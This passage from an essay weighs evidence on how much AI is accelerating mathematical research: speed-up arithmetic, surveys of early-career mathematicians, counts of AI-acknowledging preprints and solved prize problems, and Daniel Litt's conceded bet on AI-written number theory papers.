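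If AI reduced the time for the affected work to zero, a 15% overall speed-up would mean that this work had been about 13% of the total, and a 50% speed-up would mean a third. These are minimum shares, since the work still takes some time. If AI only doubled the speed of the affected work, the shares would be about 26% and 67%. A huge gain on a small part of the work and a modest gain on most of it can produce the same overall speed-up, but both writers describe something closer to the first.

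Both figures are personal estimates, and a researcher inside an AI company might give a higher one. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes a wide gap between public and proprietary systems in First Proof's first round.

The formula also assumes that people keep doing the same work. dynomight doubts that this is the right comparison. If batteries cost 1% as much, people would spend less on them but would also redesign the energy system around them. Mathematicians may likewise use AI on projects they would never have attempted before, and the formula doesn't count these.

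### Surveys and counts

Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) ran the largest recent survey, *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, which collected answers from 268 graduate students and postdocs between 17 September and 8 October. It doesn't measure how much AI speeds up research. They describe it as an informal temperature check and distributed it through colleagues and word of mouth, so the respondents aren't a random sample.

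The written replies vary widely. One person reported a significant increase in the speed of research and the strength of results. Another worked on several projects at once and spent more time formulating problems. A third wrote that AI tools often "slow me down" because checking the output took longer than doing the work without them. A fourth had become less likely to get stuck, but had missed a few obvious observations because the AI hadn't suggested them.

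AI can also slow down people who didn't choose to use it. One respondent needed to understand an AI-generated paper before continuing with a project, but couldn't understand the statement of its main theorem. None of the human authors could explain it clearly, and the project had been stuck for several weeks. Other respondents had stopped discussing unfinished work or avoided well-known conjectures for fear that AI would prove the results first. An estimate of the time AI saves its users leaves out these effects.

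Paper counts show rapid change, but mostly in output. Abrishami (2026) reports in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Only 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. METR found that monthly arXiv submissions in combinatorics rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, after averaging 368 in 2025, but warns against treating submissions as a measure of discovery. The increase is compatible with the much smaller gains that Pixton and dynomight report, because people can write more papers without making discoveries proportionately faster.

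The number of famous problems solved is a cruder measure, but it is harder to inflate. In August, METR found that AI had helped solve only three problems from several well-known lists that year, and called this weak evidence of acceleration. The evidence became much stronger in the autumn. Mathematicians had settled one of the seven Clay prize problems between 2000 and the summer of 2026. Between September and November, AI helped settle two more, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. This is an extraordinary acceleration in solving problems, but it doesn't measure how much faster anyone is learning the new mathematics or building on it.

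### Litt's bet and the weaker stages

AI has often progressed in mathematics faster than people forecast. Willison (2025) quotes Litt writing in July 2025 that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. Litt listed obstacles including long-term planning, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. The proof came 16 months later. A month before the proof, Terence Tao publicly estimated that people and AI would prove the hypothesis together around 2050, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026).

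Litt had also bet against rapid progress. In March 2025 he staked $750 against $250 from the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu that, by 2030, AI would not autonomously produce number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. Litt was to judge the papers' quality. He conceded in early August 2026, after OpenAI announced its ten results. He explained in Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* that AI hadn't yet met the condition but that he expected it to do so very soon.

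In the interview, he also says he had assumed that a system able to produce one *Annals* paper could produce any of them, but found that AI's best work covered "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do". Models had acquired some of the missing abilities sooner than he expected, and had not needed others because they were so far ahead of people in other areas. AI can therefore still lack an ability and do work that once seemed to require it. For example, an AI that never learns to build theories might still solve problems that mathematicians expected to require a new theory.

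This supports Litt's advice against rebuilding the profession around AI's current weaknesses. "If the models remain incapable in some domain, we can adjust later," he writes in his September essay.

Waiting is also risky. In the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues, 69.9% of respondents said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months, and almost all respondents answered before OpenAI's October release. If many mathematicians leave, universities may find it hard to rebuild expertise that turns out to be needed. And if the aim is for people to understand mathematics, exposition is worth rewarding however good AI becomes at it. Litt shares that aim, and he says his proposed reforms depend only on the premise that producing mathematical text is becoming separate from understanding it.

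Others expect AI's limits to last longer. Baker says some colleagues believe that something about human creativity is special and non-mechanical, though he thinks the evidence points decisively the other way. *On AI and Progress in Mathematics* (2026) compares AI to a miner working through the territory that existing mathematics makes accessible. Unexpected definitions and viewpoints may lie outside that territory, but once people add one, AI can explore the new territory around it, so this limit keeps moving.

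The explanations based on training and missing records give little reason to expect a permanent gap. Companies could pay experts to score definitions and explanations. AI systems also now produce long records of their own failed attempts, and Li and colleagues suggest training on such records to improve research judgement. These methods may be slow or disappointing, since expert scores are expensive and training on records full of poor decisions may not improve judgement. But they directly address the supposed causes of the gap.

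Human understanding would limit the pace even if the gap closed. dynomight argues that a person who wants to understand the mathematics can go only so fast, however good AI becomes, but expects that research could still go much faster with people involved. As a rough estimate from the formula, if AI did 90% of today's work ten times as fast and people spent as long as before on the remaining 10%, research would go about five times as fast. Even with much faster AI, it could never go more than ten times as fast unless people also learned to understand mathematics faster.
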